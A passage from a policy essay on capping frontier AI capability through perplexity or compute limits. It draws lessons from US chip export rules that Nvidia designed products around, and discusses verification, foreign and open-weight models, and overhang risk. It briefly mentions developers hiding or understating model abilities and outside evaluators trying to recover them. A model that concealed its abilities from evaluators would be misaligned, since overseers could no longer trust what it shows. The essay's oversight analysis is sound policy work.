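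In October 2023 the department dropped the test of link speed and relied on the processing score, along with a measure of performance per unit of chip area to stop firms from building large systems out of small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 2,368, just under 2,400, one of the new rule's thresholds. The rule was aimed at training, and it again left another route to capability open. Although the H20 was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, it had more memory and could read it faster, which suits running a model and generating the long answers that reinforcement learning requires.

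The US closed that gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20, then allowed sales again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia had lobbied against the restrictions throughout. The precedent suggests that a regulator with the authority to do so can repair a badly chosen measure within about a year, but that the repaired rule still depends on political support. It also suggests that firms will design products to fit a rule's numerical threshold as soon as they know it. A perplexity cap would set a similar threshold, and AI developers could adjust a model's loss more easily than Nvidia could redesign a chip.

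### Caps under the four conditions

Capability caps cost more to comply with than any of the financial limits on model form. A lender loses little by adding sensible monotonicity constraints, whereas a capability cap restricts what an AI developer sells. The loss would also begin at once if the cap were near the frontier. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. A cap at the level of Fable 5.2 would force Anthropic to stop using a model that its staff already had. Banks apparently underestimated risk to save capital, and AI developers could gain much more by understating a model's capability.

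Verifying limits would require access to models that the public never sees. Outsiders cannot calculate training compute or perplexity from a finished product, and developers normally keep both secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access similar to its own risk staff's. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made the same commitment. Such evaluators could inspect training code and try to recover abilities that a developer had hidden, as Larsen and colleagues recommend. Unlike a licensing authority, however, voluntary evaluators could report a breach but not stop the training run.

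The greatest weakness of a national cap is that it doesn't cover foreign developers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October. If the United States alone capped its developers, Chinese developers could match the capped models within months, although going further might take them longer without American models to learn from.

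Downloadable models also limit what later rules can achieve, because a government can order a company to switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies people have already saved. Ivanov's results suggest that further training can keep raising the capability of models at a given perplexity, and someone outside the agreement could do that training on a base model released before the cap. The gap between downloadable and unreleased models is probably wider than Raschka's figure. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's 0.237, and Fable 5.2 was still the company's best released model in early December. The gap leaves regulators some time to act on what they find inside a developer before similar abilities become downloadable.

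No authority yet has the power to set and revise a cap. The European Commission can adjust the threshold at which duties apply, and SB 53 requires a California agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but neither law lets officials license training runs. Revision is part of OpenAI's proposal from the start, which is an advantage over the Classic FICO requirement. But competing companies would have to agree on each new limit, and each would know which level suited its own next model.

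### The case for a cap that leaks

Supporters of caps can argue that frontier AI is easier to monitor than the models used in credit and insurance. Thousands of lenders can fit a boosted model on an ordinary computer, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC needs. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips is also hard to conceal because it uses about 150 megawatts. A few governments could therefore monitor most of the world's AI computing power.

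These points apply more strongly to limits on total computing power than to limits on single training runs. McCandlish's disclosure shows that a frontier model may need only a modest share of a developer's chips, but the experiments behind it still need many more. A developer would therefore find it harder to satisfy a limit on its total research compute by making the final run more efficient. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to distinguish research from serving customers on the same machines, so they would need access to the work as well as a count of the chips.

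Supporters also argue that a cap need not be perfect. Ivanov observes that halving the pace of progress is better than doing nothing. Larsen and colleagues support the perplexity proposal even though they think developers might use post-training alone to build an AI that outperforms the best human researchers. They expect auditors to notice the worst gaming of the standard and would amend it as problems appeared, much as the Commerce Department amended its chip rule.

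Larsen and colleagues worry most about an overhang, meaning progress that accumulates while a cap prevents developers from using it. Suppose a cap lasts a year, during which researchers find algorithms that would have raised models' scores by 12 points. When the cap ends, developers apply all of them over three months. Each improvement arrives three to twelve months later than it would have without the cap. This gives people time to prepare, but they then face a year's change in three months. Developers outside the agreement could also get the unused algorithms through theft or leaks. Larsen and colleagues think the extra time is usually worth this risk, especially if regulators lift the cap gradually, and they would prefer a version that also limits research on algorithms.

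The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a waiting period before a developer uses each new model for capabilities research. A waiting period sets no capability limit for a developer to stay under, although someone must still define what counts as a new model. It also delays a developer by days or weeks instead of a whole generation of models, so rivals have less to gain by refusing. But a short wait cannot substitute for a cap if evaluators find a danger that nobody knows how to fix.
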